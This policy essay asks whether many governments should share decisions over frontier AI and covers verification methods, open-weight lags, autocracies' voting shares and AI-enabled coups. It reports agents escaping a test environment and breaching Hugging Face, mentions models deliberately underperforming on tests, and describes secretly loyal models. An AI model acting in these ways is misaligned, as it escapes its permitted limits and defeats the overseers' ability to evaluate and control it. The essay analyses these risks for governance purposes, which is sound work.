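Secrecy is worth less if competitors soon publish something just as good. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched the score of the best model with downloadable weights. On 3 December 2026, the best such open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 on an index of general ability. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

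Other estimates are mostly longer. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its index, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) calculated about 4.4 months from the length of the tasks models can complete. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten on tests with private ones, perhaps because some developers tune their models to the public tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a lag of six to seven months in hacking, the ability that matters most in many arguments for secrecy.

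These figures allow an estimate of the risk the extra delegates would add. Suppose stolen weights give a thief an advantage only until an equally good open-weight model appears, 93 days after release. A leak on day 30 then gives the thief a 63-day head start, and a leak after day 93 gives none. The next table is based on the earlier assumed leak rate of 0.1% a year and the extreme assumption that all 200 delegates get full access to the weights.

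| Insiders at first | Average head start lost | With 200 delegates |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.2 days | 3.5 days |
| 1,000 | 10.9 days | 12.9 days |
| 5,000 | 40.4 days | 41.5 days |

The delegates shorten the developer's lead by between one and about two days on average. That loss is small, but it grows roughly with the square of the lead when few people hold the secret. If the lead were six and a half months, as in hacking, 200 delegates would shorten it by about ten days for a developer with 100 insiders.

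An average can also obscure unlikely but severe harms. If a terrorist group stole a model that could help it make a weapon, even a few weeks of early access could be disastrous. The three-month figure may understate what secrecy protects. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so an insider who saw unreleased work could give away a longer lead. Stolen training methods could keep helping a rival long after any one model was out of date.

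A lead of three to seven months is still useful if defenders spend it repairing the flaws that a new model can find. This is the argument for the restricted pre-release modelled in *The Oracle's Gambit*. It is a reason to withhold the newest weights and details of unrepaired flaws from almost everyone, including most of a developer's own staff, but a weak reason to deny a country a vote on whether the model is released.

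American companies can't lengthen the lead much just by guarding their secrets better, because it also depends on when Moonshot, Amazon and others publish their weights. The best open-weight model overall and the best one for hacking both come from Chinese developers. A government that wanted to keep dangerous capabilities private for longer would therefore need Chinese cooperation, which would be hard to get without offering China some say in the rules.

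## Can countries take part in decisions without receiving dangerous capabilities?

A party can have a vote on frontier AI without access to the technology, or access without a vote, although people who fear leaks assume the two go together. The organisations that Anthropic allowed to use Mythos Preview had access to a dangerous capability but no vote on its release. Conversely, a government could vote on a model's release without ever running the model. It would still need enough information to vote sensibly, and the difficulty is providing that without giving away anything dangerous.

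### What a voter needs to know

| Decision | What a voter must know | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a training run | How large the run is, what abilities the developer expects, how it will protect the weights, and what results would make it stop | Training methods, code and data |
| Approving a release | What harm the model could help with, how well its safeguards work, who would get it, and whether anyone could withdraw it later | Weights, training methods, ways around the safeguards, and the dangerous answers that testers obtained |
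| Ordering a halt | What harm is under way, why the evidence points to this model, what else depends on it, and whether the order has worked | Weights, training methods, and details of the flaws the model is exploiting |

Information about training methods is hard to withhold from voters entirely, because regulators often judge a training run by how much computation it uses. The draft treaty from Forethought, for example, would require approval for runs above 10^27 operations. If a developer has secretly found a method ten times as efficient, a run of 10^26 operations could produce an equally capable model without needing approval. Voters would have to know how much computation the method saves, though not how it works.

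When countries vote on whether to release a model, the evidence that it is dangerous can itself be dangerous. To find out whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, testers may have to obtain instructions from it. The countries need to know whether those instructions would have worked, but they don't need to read them.

Deciding on a halt requires less technical knowledge than other decisions about a model, but leaves the least time to acquire it. The US government took two of the most capable American models offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026, according to Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. A government with authority over the company that runs a model can halt the model without holding a copy of its weights.

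### Votes without weapons secrets

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Most of the 35 seats on its Board of Governors belong to countries without nuclear weapons, whose votes count as much as those of the nuclear powers. In February 2006 the Board voted 27 to 3, with five abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. The evidence included a document from A. Q. Khan's network about shaping uranium metal into hemispheres, a step in making a bomb. The inspectors told the Board what the document was about without passing on the instructions.

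Some findings go to even fewer people. When Libya gave up its weapons programme in 2003, it had bomb designs from the same network. The IAEA let only inspectors from nuclear-armed states examine them, because showing them to anyone else would have spread the weapons knowledge the agency is meant to contain.

Inspections also use managed access, in which the host may hide its secrets but must help the inspectors answer their question in some other way. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can also insist that the inspectors test samples only for the chemicals the treaty covers, or that they inspect only a limited number of rooms, which they choose at random.

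This secrecy makes the inspection less certain. If inspectors may enter 10 of 40 similar rooms and the host is hiding something in one of them, they have a 25% chance of choosing that room. If the forbidden work takes up four rooms, the chance of finding at least one rises to 70%. Managed access is therefore better at finding large violations than small ones, so it is better suited to detecting frontier training than the theft of a single file.

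Governments don't always accept even this much intrusion. The treaty against biological weapons still has no standing inspection system, and an article in War on the Rocks lists disputes over commercial confidentiality among the reasons negotiations to create one failed. The same equipment can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and it often sits in buildings that hold trade secrets. The article places frontier computing somewhere between nuclear technology and biotechnology. A large training cluster is easy to find, but the company that owns it has as many secrets to protect from competitors as a drug maker does.

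### Checking a warhead without seeing inside it

A disarmament treaty may require a country to prove that the object it is about to dismantle is a real warhead. A measurement precise enough to prove this would normally reveal its design. In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a solution based on the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

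1. The two sides choose a reference warhead that both believe to be genuine, such as one the inspector picks at random from a deployed missile.
2. Out of the inspector's sight, the host prepares two identical sets of neutron detectors. Each detector already holds a count, equal to a fixed total minus the number of neutrons that should pass through a genuine warhead at that point.
3. The inspector decides at random which set goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the object in question.
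4. The host sends the same beam of neutrons through both, and the neutrons that get through add to the stored counts.
5. The inspector reads the detectors. If the two objects match, every detector shows the fixed total, apart from random variation.

Suppose the fixed total is 10,000 and 3,000 neutrons should pass through the warhead at one point. The host stores 7,000 counts in the detector for that point, which then reads about 10,000 after the test. At a denser point where only 1,000 neutrons get through, the host stores 9,000, and the reading is again about 10,000. The inspector sees the same number everywhere and learns nothing about the design. The usual random variation in this count is about 100 (the square root of 10,000). If the host had swapped in a lighter metal that let 3,500 neutrons through at the first point, the reading would be about 10,500, which exceeds the expected total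 by five times the usual variation.

A dishonest host could prepare one set of detectors for the real warhead and another to suit a fake. But the host doesn't know which set the inspector will use on which warhead, so each round has a 50% chance of exposing the fake. The chance of going undetected for ten rounds is 1 in 1,024. Cheating would also make the readings uneven, which could reveal part of the design the host wanted to protect.

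The 2014 proposal relied on computer simulations. Two years later, a team that included Glaser and Goldston showed that the method worked on arrangements of metal cubes, but it has not yet become part of a treaty.

The closest equivalent in AI is checking that the model a company runs is the one that passed its tests. Software can compute a short fingerprint of the weights, which changes if anyone alters them, and an inspector can compare fingerprints without seeing either model. But the warhead method only shows that one object matches another. Voters mostly want to know whether a model is dangerous, and there is no reference object for that. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) similarly argues that nuclear verification in general rests on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, and that AI has no comparable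 way to detect harmful outcomes in advance.

### Testing a model without handing it over

Much of the work on checking AI assumes an agreement between the United States and China. Just Security's *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026), by Martin and Kelly, argues that mutual restraint is rational for both countries. Its sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), argues that limits on frontier development can be verified, reported and independently audited. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), by Shih, Song and other Chinese and Western researchers, examines how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that each side can check.

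Methods for verifying a deal between the United States and China also help countries outside it. Anything an American company is willing to show a Chinese inspector should be safe to show Brazil or Kenya. If the United States and China can verify each other's restraint, they will have solved most of the problem of informing other voting countries.

The most mature method is structured access, in which outsiders use or test a model under set conditions without receiving its weights. Companies already provide this every day. It reveals how the model behaves, and persistent users can copy some of its abilities through distillation. With ordinary access, if a model refuses to help with a weapon, the tester can't tell whether it lacks the ability or was only trained to refuse. A thief could remove the refusals, so voting countries need test results from a version without them. Only a few trusted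 testers should have access to that version.

Public institutes can be those testers. Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal right to test models before release and does so by agreement with the developers (Ansari, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). A developer could therefore withdraw when it expects a bad result. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing before the most advanced models are released. The institute learns a lot about a model, but a foreign government that votes on the release needs only the institute's findings.

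Testing has its own dangers. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British institute all announced serious failures to contain AI agents, according to LawAI (2026). In one of them, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If every voting country ran its own tests, such failures could happen in many more places, so it would be safer for them to share a few well-protected testing sites.

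### Secure computing environments

A secure computing environment is a protected part of a chip that even the computer's owner should be unable to look into. The developer loads an encrypted model and the tester loads an encrypted set of questions. The chip decrypts both inside the protected area, runs the test and issues a signed statement of the result, along with fingerprints of the model and the test. The tester never sees the weights, and the developer can't train the model to pass the test because it never sees the questions. A voter could receive only the score and the proof that it came from the right model.

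Ansari finds that this needs more research before governments can rely on it for AI. Nvidia's H100 chip has the basic features, but the versions Ansari reviewed protected one chip at a time, while frontier training uses hundreds or thousands together. Nvidia planned to support groups of chips in a later generation. Attackers have also repeatedly extracted secrets from protected areas in ordinary processors, sometimes by measuring power use or timing. Checking a single test result is therefore much closer to practical use than proving what happened during a whole training run.

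*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting in May of more than 100 researchers and engineers who work on such evidence. They also discussed zero-knowledge proofs for AI and recomputation, in which a checker repeats part of a calculation to see whether the answer matches. But all these methods prove only that a particular claim is true. If the test was too easy, or the model deliberately did badly on it, even a perfectly secure environment would certify a misleading score.

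### Verifying what computers are doing

A country that has agreed to limit training needs to know that others are keeping to the limit. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains why computing is easier to monitor than data or algorithms. Inspectors can find and measure the big data centres that large-scale development requires, and states can restrict the supply of chips, all without seeing a model.

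Ansari rates data centre inspections, power monitoring and cloud companies' billing records as tools that could be deployed now. Power use can show that a site is busy, but it can't by itself distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Software that analyses power use, network traffic and chip activity has identified training with 95% accuracy in tests where nobody was trying to deceive it.

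Software that detects AI training can be accurate and still raise mostly false alarms when training is rare. Suppose a cloud company runs 10,000 large jobs a month, 50 of which are AI training, and the software classifies about 95% of each kind correctly. It would flag about 48 of the training runs and 498 other jobs, so about nine in ten alarms would be false. Inspectors would need other evidence to tell which alarms were real, and that could mean looking at customers' work.

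To verify a slowdown, companies could instead disclose how much of their computing goes to each kind of work, as Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They concede that basic disclosure would be too easy to cheat, but estimate that additional auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's computing, a developer with a million chips could hide the work of 60,000, enough for a substantial training run. Voters could be confident that most of the computing had moved to other uses, but could not rule out secret training.

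A stricter approach would ban training and check that data centres only run approved models. In *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) warns against relying on this approach alone. Checking that training stays within agreed limits would be harder, but would let some training continue. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026) judges that neither kind of tool is ready. A pause agreed today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, and better tools would later allow the data centres to reopen.

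Chips that count their own operations could eventually do much of this checking. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Even if serious work had started in April 2026, they would not be common until between late 2031 and 2034. For the next few years, countries would have to rely on inspections, audits and company records when they vote.

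### Splitting the key to a model

Forethought's proposed AGI project would give its members joint control over access to the model. If doing so proves technically feasible, the project would encrypt the model's weights and distribute parts among the nine founders. Six founders would have to agree to unlock the weights.

Secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, could let countries take part in decisions without receiving dangerous capabilities by splitting the short key that unlocks the weights among several holders. Suppose the key is the number 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The project picks a secret slope at random, say 4, and draws a line that starts at 7 and rises by 4 at each step. The three holders receive the next three points, 11, 15 and 19. Any two points are enough to draw the line and trace it back to 7, but a single point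 is consistent with any starting value. To require six of nine holders, the project would use a curve that takes six points to determine. Real systems use a form of arithmetic in which five holders who pooled their points would learn nothing about the key.

A founder could therefore share in the decision without gaining the ability to run the model. Any four founders could keep the weights locked by refusing to take part. But any six could unlock them, so six allies could do it without the United States, which the American government would be unlikely to accept.

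The greater weakness is that a chip has to decrypt the weights to run the model. Whoever controls the data centre could copy them then, and half the project's computing would be in the United States. The weights also exist in usable form during training, before anyone has split the key. Secret sharing is a mature way to protect a model in storage, but protecting one in use would also require secure computing at a scale not yet available.

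A related idea would let a large training run start only after several governments have approved it with cryptographic signatures. Ansari credits the idea to Belfield (2025, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*) and others, and rates it as speculative. There is no prototype, and nobody has settled what should happen if one government fails to respond.

### Is the vote empty if the voter can't see the evidence?

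All these arrangements leave most voters dependent on someone else's account of the evidence. A government that has never tested a model has to trust whoever summarises the results, and the summary could be wrong or slanted. If the government approves whatever the summary recommends, it has no real say in the decision. Much of the evidence also comes from the developer. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that California's frontier AI law lets companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check the claims.

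The UN Security Council faced this problem over Iraq. In December 2002 Iraq submitted a declaration of about 12,000 pages on its weapons programmes. The five permanent members, all nuclear powers, received the full text, while the ten elected members got a version without the passages that might help someone build a weapon. Two months later the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the Council that secret intelligence showed Iraq was hiding weapons. The elected members couldn't examine the sources, and the main claims turned out to be false.

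But the elected members' votes still mattered. In March 2003 the United States, Britain and Spain gave up on a resolution that would have cleared the way for war, because they could not find the nine votes they needed and France was threatening a veto. Unconvinced members could withhold their support. They could also compare Powell's account with that of the head of the IAEA, who had told them that documents about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic. The invasion went ahead anyway, without the Council's approval.

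The objection is weaker for decisions where nothing happens without approval. If a developer needs votes to train or release a model, doubtful governments can refuse until they see better evidence, which gives the developer a reason to provide it. But they may also hold up a useful model because they don't understand it. Voters most need someone they already trust when deciding whether to halt a model, because it keeps running while they hesitate.

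One remedy is a permanent expert staff that works for all the members, as the IAEA's does. It would examine the evidence and brief every government, including those with few AI specialists. But this would add another group of insiders who could leak secrets, and members would have to trust that no government was using the staff to spy. In the 1990s, American intelligence used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. An AI inspectorate with access to several companies' secrets would be at least as tempting to intelligence agencies.

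Members could also take turns sending cleared delegates to examine the full evidence in a guarded room and tell the others whether the summary was fair. Since delegates could memorise training methods, they should see these only when the decision depends on them. In a body of 120 countries with five one-year places, each country would get a turn only once every 24 years and would have to trust another country's delegate the rest of the time. A host might also reject delegates it disliked. States can refuse individual IAEA inspectors, and in 2023 Iran used this right to exclude several of the most experienced.

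Rival evaluators would give voters more than one account, ideally from bodies that answer to different governments. If an American and a Chinese institute reached the same conclusion about a model, a third country would have good reason to believe it. If they disagreed, the country would at least know that the summary was open to dispute. But each evaluator would need deep access, which would create another place where something could leak or escape. Brundage (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describes a highest level of assurance, with short-notice inspections and continuous monitoring designed to catch active deception, but considers it not yet feasible.

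Independent evaluation also costs money. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that one investigation cost $400,000 in tokens, the units developers use to charge for their models. The evaluation group METR investigated the Hugging Face breach with credits that OpenAI had paid for, although OpenAI's own agents had caused the breach. If three evaluators each spent $400,000 on each of 20 models a year, the total would be $24 million, before salaries. Split among 120 countries, that is $200,000 each, which even fairly poor governments could afford.

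Finding qualified people would be harder. Irwin (2026) reports in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* that too few people have the skills to staff a strong auditing system even for a proposed Massachusetts law, and that training more may take longer than many realise. Three rival teams would compete for the same specialists, many of whom work for the companies they would have to judge.

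## Would broad decision rights strengthen authoritarian governments?

The third premise of the safety objection is that many governments do not answer to their own people. This would matter even if they could vote on frontier AI without learning its secrets. A body open to every country would give votes to China, Russia and North Korea. Their rulers could trade those votes for chips and models, protect each other from criticism over AI surveillance, or delay an emergency measure that other countries need.

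The last two have precedents. In October 2022 the UN Human Rights Council, whose 47 members have one vote each, voted 19 to 17 against debating a UN report on abuses in Xinjiang, in western China. In July 2023 Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have kept an aid route into north-western Syria open for another nine months. Majority voting blocked the Xinjiang debate, but it would have kept the Syrian aid route open, because 13 of the Security Council's 15 members voted for the resolution.

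### How much of the vote would autocracies have?

The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg sorts countries into four types. Closed autocracies, such as China, hold no multiparty elections for the executive. Electoral autocracies, such as Russia, hold multiparty elections but lack the freedoms that would make them fair. Electoral democracies have free and fair elections, and liberal democracies also have courts and parliaments that can restrain the government.

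*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. About 6 billion people, 74% of the world's population, lived in the autocracies, and 7% lived in liberal democracies. Some countries are so close to the dividing line that the number of autocracies could be from 84 to 105.

These totals don't translate directly into UN votes, because V-Dem's list includes seven places without their own UN seat, such as Taiwan, Hong Kong and Kosovo, and omits 21 very small UN members, such as Tuvalu. V-Dem classes 87 of the UN's 193 members as autocracies and 85 as democracies. If each state had one vote, autocracies would have 45% of the votes, or between 41% and 52% depending on the borderline cases. With 45%, they could not pass anything alone if every member voted, but they could easily block a decision that needed two thirds.

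The next table compares this with votes weighted by population, economic output and AI computing capacity. The output shares come from adding up the International Monetary Fund's estimates for 2026. The range for autocracies' share of computing starts at 10%, which is China's share of recently added capacity in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. It ends at 28%, which adds all of the 18% outside China and the United States, although democracies hold some of that capacity too.

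| How votes are allotted | Autocracies' share | If India counted as a democracy | If the United States became an autocracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote | 45% | 45% | 46% |
| Population | 74% | 57% | 78% |
| Output at market exchange rates | 36% | 32% | 61% |
| Output adjusted for local prices | 52% | 43% | 66% |
| AI computing capacity | 10–28% | 10–28% | 82–100% |

Allocating votes by population would favour autocracies most, but the size of their majority depends heavily on India, which V-Dem classes as an electoral autocracy but many Indians would call a democracy. India's 1.4 billion people also account for much of the fall in the number of people with democratic rights, from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025, according to Our World in Data. Allocating votes by economic output would give autocracies a narrow majority if output is adjusted for local prices, but about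 a third of votes at market exchange rates. The Globalist's *The Global Authoritarian Alliance* (2026) puts their share of output at nearly 50% in 2022, double that of the 1990s.

Allocating votes by computing capacity looks safest for democracy and comes closest to the present distribution of power. But the United States would have more than two thirds of the votes, so the result would depend on it staying democratic. Giving each state one vote would make the result least sensitive to any single country's politics.

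### Do autocracies vote together?

Autocracies often disagree with each other, which makes these shares matter less. V-Dem classifies both Russia and Ukraine as electoral autocracies. In March 2022, all but 52 members of the UN General Assembly voted to demand that Russia withdraw from Ukraine. Even if all 52 were autocracies, at least 35 of today's 87 autocracies must have supported the demand. A month later, the Assembly suspended Russia from the Human Rights Council by 93 votes to 24.

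Democracies don't always vote together either. Bolivia, Namibia, Nepal and Senegal, all democracies on V-Dem's latest list, voted with China against holding the Xinjiang debate. If those four had switched sides, the motion would have passed by 21 votes to 15. Somalia, a closed autocracy, voted for the debate. China presumably got much of its support through trade, loans and diplomacy, which would also work on small democracies in an AI body, even one that excluded autocracies.

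### The UN Cybercrime Convention

The UN cybercrime treaty is probably the closest precedent for how authoritarian governments could use votes on digital technology. Russia had refused to join the Budapest Convention, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty that helps police share electronic evidence across borders, and campaigned for a UN treaty instead. In December 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to start negotiations. The United States and the European Union's members voted against. The 79 supporters made up 41% of the UN's membership, so a bloc with less than half the seats can win when enough others abstain.

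Russia got the UN cybercrime treaty it had sought, but not with the text it wanted. Its 2021 draft would have created international offences for extremism and for inciting subversive activities, and negotiators dropped both. In August 2024 Iran asked them to delete a clause saying that nothing in the treaty permits the suppression of human rights. The request failed, with 23 governments in favour, 102 against and 26 abstaining. The General Assembly adopted the final text without a vote that December.

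Human Rights Watch, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and other rights groups still consider the treaty dangerous. It requires countries to help each other collect electronic evidence of any "serious crime", defined as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years under national law, whether or not it involves hacking. A government that imprisons its critics or gay people for that long could ask other countries for their data. A country may refuse a request that it believes is meant to punish someone's political opinions, but it doesn't have to. The groups also fear prosecutions of researchers who break into systems to find flaws, which is a common way of testing AI models.

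The negotiations support part of the objection. Authoritarian governments set the agenda, and they can now use a UN treaty to help each other pursue dissidents, even if democracies object. But the treaty binds only countries that ratify it. An AI body that wrote treaties for countries to accept or reject would give these governments about as much power as they had in the negotiations, while one that made binding decisions by majority vote would give them more.

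### Interpol and clubs of autocrats

An authoritarian government may not need to win a vote to misuse an international body. Any of Interpol's 196 member countries can request a red notice, which asks police worldwide to find a person and, in many countries, to arrest them pending extradition. Interpol's constitution forbids political cases, but its staff check thousands of requests a year and sometimes approve bad ones. In November 2018, Thai police arrested Hakeem al-Araibi, a Bahraini footballer who had criticised his government and had refugee status in Australia. Bahrain had obtained a red notice against him in breach of Interpol's policy on refugees. Interpol cancelled the notice within days, but he spent more than two months in custody.

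Red notices resemble the alerts in the hypothetical AI agreement described earlier, where one council member could make the director demand a developer's logs. Those logs can contain users' conversations with a model, so an authoritarian government could report an invented attack to try to learn what its exiled opponents had asked the model. The director would have to check each alert, as Interpol does, or remove personal data before any government saw the logs. Punishing abuse would also help. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Interpol began to review Russian requests centrally before other countries could see them, though it did not expel Russia.

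Research suggests that whether an international organisation helps autocrats stay in power depends heavily on who else belongs to it. The political scientist Maria Debre studied autocratic governments from 1946 to 2010 and found that they lasted longer if they belonged to regional organisations made up mainly of other autocracies. These organisations can supply money and uncritical election observers, and can discourage outsiders from interfering. They seemed to protect rulers from popular unrest but not from military coups. Jon Pevehouse had earlier found that membership in regional organisations composed mainly of democracies made an authoritarian state more likely to become democratic.

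By V-Dem's count, a universal AI body would be almost evenly divided between democracies and autocracies, and these studies provide little evidence about such a mixture. They do suggest a risk in excluding autocracies, because the excluded countries could form their own club with no democratic members to object.

### A right to stop AI or a right to use it

An authoritarian government's gains also depend on which decision right it receives. A vote on whether a company may release a model, or a right to halt a training run, gives it no new means of surveillance or censorship. Model weights or advanced chips might, even if the government had no vote. A government that wants AI for repression can already download a capable open-weight model, and facial recognition cameras don't need frontier AI.

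A halt right can still do harm. Earlier calculations suggested that the number of votes needed for a halt should exceed the number of likely abusers by two. A council of 15 with the same share of autocracies as the UN would have about seven. If all seven were ready to abuse the right together, the threshold would have to be nine, which the other eight governments could not reach by themselves. The low thresholds that worked well for nine trustworthy holders would therefore be unsafe in a universal council whose autocracies acted as a bloc.

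One remedy is to require at least two votes for a halt from each of two groups, one autocratic and one democratic. If each democracy has a 1% chance of a false alarm in any year, as assumed earlier, the seven autocracies could exploit a mistake by the democracies in only about 0.3% of years. If every member voted honestly and had a 70% chance of recognising a real danger, the council would stop it 99.5% of the time. But each group could also protect its own models. A dangerous Chinese model would keep running if six of the seven autocracies refused to halt it.

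That would leave other countries no worse off, since none of them can halt a Chinese model today. An authoritarian bloc could do more harm if the rules also stopped governments from acting alone, for instance by shutting down a model on their own territory.

### China's proposals for a global body

China's plans, as written, are more inclusive than the G7's idea of access for "trusted partners". Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative calls for all countries to have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size or social system, and for AI to stay under human control. In July 2025, China added an action plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh describe the plans as an attempt to balance development with safety concerns, including the risk that people lose control of the technology. The plans come with what Stan calls cheap or free models.

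The 2023 initiative also stresses national sovereignty and opposes using AI to interfere in other countries' internal affairs or social systems. Beijing could cite that principle to deflect criticism of censorship in China. But Barbados, a liberal democracy by V-Dem's measure, also relies on sovereignty when it asks for the power to cut off an American model on its territory.

China and the United States have also shown that they can support the same text. In 2024 each sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution on AI and co-sponsored the other's, and both passed without a vote. The American resolution calls on all countries to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law. So many autocracies probably accepted it because it isn't binding.

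China would gain influence from hosting the new organisation, particularly over technical standards and countries that depend on its models. It would gain little control over American developers, because the United States hasn't joined and the organisation therefore cannot give them orders. The organisation could constrain frontier AI only if China accepted limits on its own companies, so a fair test of the proposal is whether other members could vote to stop a Chinese training run.

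### A coalition of democracies

People who want to share decisions without empowering autocrats often propose a coalition of democracies. Forethought favours one led by the United States and compares it with a project led by the UN. It expects the coalition to be more feasible, make fewer concessions to authoritarian countries and avoid deadlock in the Security Council. It also thinks democracies are more likely to reflect on moral questions and to compromise. But it acknowledges that a coalition would be less legitimate and less likely to include China, which could lead to racing or conflict.

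To reduce the second drawback, the proposal leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, which should make it easier for China to join later. Members would promise not to use AI to violate the sovereignty of countries that stay out but accept the limits on training. Countries that reject the limits would lose all AI-related trade. China would therefore have to accept rules written by the United States and its allies or face something close to an embargo.

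Exclusion has not stopped China from building frontier AI so far. American export controls restrict China far more than denying it a vote would, but it is still only a few months behind. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million of Nvidia's H100 chips through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of China's total computing power. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies use remotely together make up almost half. China is also making more of its own chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the country's main source of AI computing power, at least by the chips' rated speed.

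Export controls on chips do seem to slow China down. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. But the delay comes from a shortage of chips. Denying China a vote would not reduce its supply, and would rule out any agreed limit on what China does with the chips it has.

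### When a member turns authoritarian

A coalition of democracies also has to stay democratic. Nord and colleagues find that the United States lost its status as a liberal democracy in 2025, for the first time in over 50 years, although its elections remained sound. Congress's power to restrain the president fell to its lowest level in more than a century. Since 2000, only six countries have fallen further in a single year on V-Dem's index of liberal democracy, five after military coups and the sixth, Tunisia, when its president seized extra powers. Britain, another of Forethought's nine founding countries, is also becoming less democratic by V-Dem's measure, and Canada is an electoral democracy, which leaves six liberal democracies among the nine.

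The number of liberal democracies in the world fell from 45 in 2009 to 31 in 2025, a decline of about 2.3% a year. If that rate applied to each of the six, the chance that at least one would stop being a liberal democracy within five years would be about 50%. Rich, long-established democracies are usually more stable than that rate suggests, but many people would have said the same of the United States.

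It is difficult to remove a member that has become authoritarian. V-Dem classified Hungary as an electoral autocracy at the end of 2025, yet Hungary still had its vote in the European Union, including a veto over foreign policy. In 2018 the European Parliament had begun the procedure for suspending that vote, which requires the other governments to agree unanimously that the member has seriously and persistently broken the EU's values. An AI coalition would need an easier rule, but such a rule would be hard to write if the member in question owned half the data centres.

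Forethought argues that a coalition is less likely to become authoritarian than a single democracy, because each member fears domination by the others and will demand checks. Few democratic leaders want to be autocrats, so the median leader is also very unlikely to want this. If each of nine leaders independently had a 5% chance of wanting to be an autocrat, the chance that at least five did would be about 1 in 30,000. But this applies only if the leaders have equal votes. In Forethought's proposal, the United States could win ordinary votes alone, so for those decisions the relevant chance is still 5%, the same as without a coalition.

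The argument supports equal votes among democracies over both the present arrangement and a universal body. The UN has 87 autocracies and 85 democracies, so its median government would be close to the line between the two. Governments' independence from one another is also doubtful, since V-Dem found 44 countries becoming more autocratic at the same time, and leaders may copy each other.

### Could narrow control make it easier to seize power?

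Limiting decisions to a few people also risks dictatorship. So far, anyone seizing power has needed many people to cooperate, and those people can refuse. When South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law in December 2024, he sent troops to parliament. Many of the soldiers carried out their orders reluctantly, and lawmakers got past them and voted down martial law within three hours of the declaration.

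Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a ruler needs. They describe three dangers. The head of a state or company could deploy AI systems that are openly loyal to one person. Someone could train a secret loyalty into a model that others then use throughout the government or the army. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or designing weapons. All three are easier to bring about if few people can see how developers train and use the best models.

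Wider decision rights could help with the first two. Forethought's draft treaty suggests that the agreed limits on an AI's values should prevent loyalty to any single country or person. An outside government that had a vote on those limits, and inspectors to check them, would have a strong reason to look for hidden loyalty to a foreign president. Votes alone would not be enough, because a leader who already controlled the data centres could ignore them.

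Exclusive access is harder to deal with. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing powerful capabilities among several groups so that none has a monopoly, for example by giving a country's legislature and courts access as well as its executive. Countries can do much of this without involving foreign governments. Giving every government access would make power more concentrated in many countries, because an autocrat could use the systems to replace his own soldiers and officials.

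## Does wider participation improve judgments about AI risk?

Defenders of wider decision rights also argue that a broad group would make fewer mistakes. They think the people who now decide about frontier AI have such similar training, jobs and beliefs that they tend to overlook the same dangers. Yang and Sandberg (2022), in *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, note that the outcome of most risky situations depends on how well human groups, including governments and scientific communities, perform.

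Beliefs can be especially similar within one company. According to a Washington Post report cited in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), Dario Amodei leads Anthropic's staff through essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks, which have established a "constellation of beliefs". Those beliefs may be right, but consulting more people who share them is a poor way to test them.

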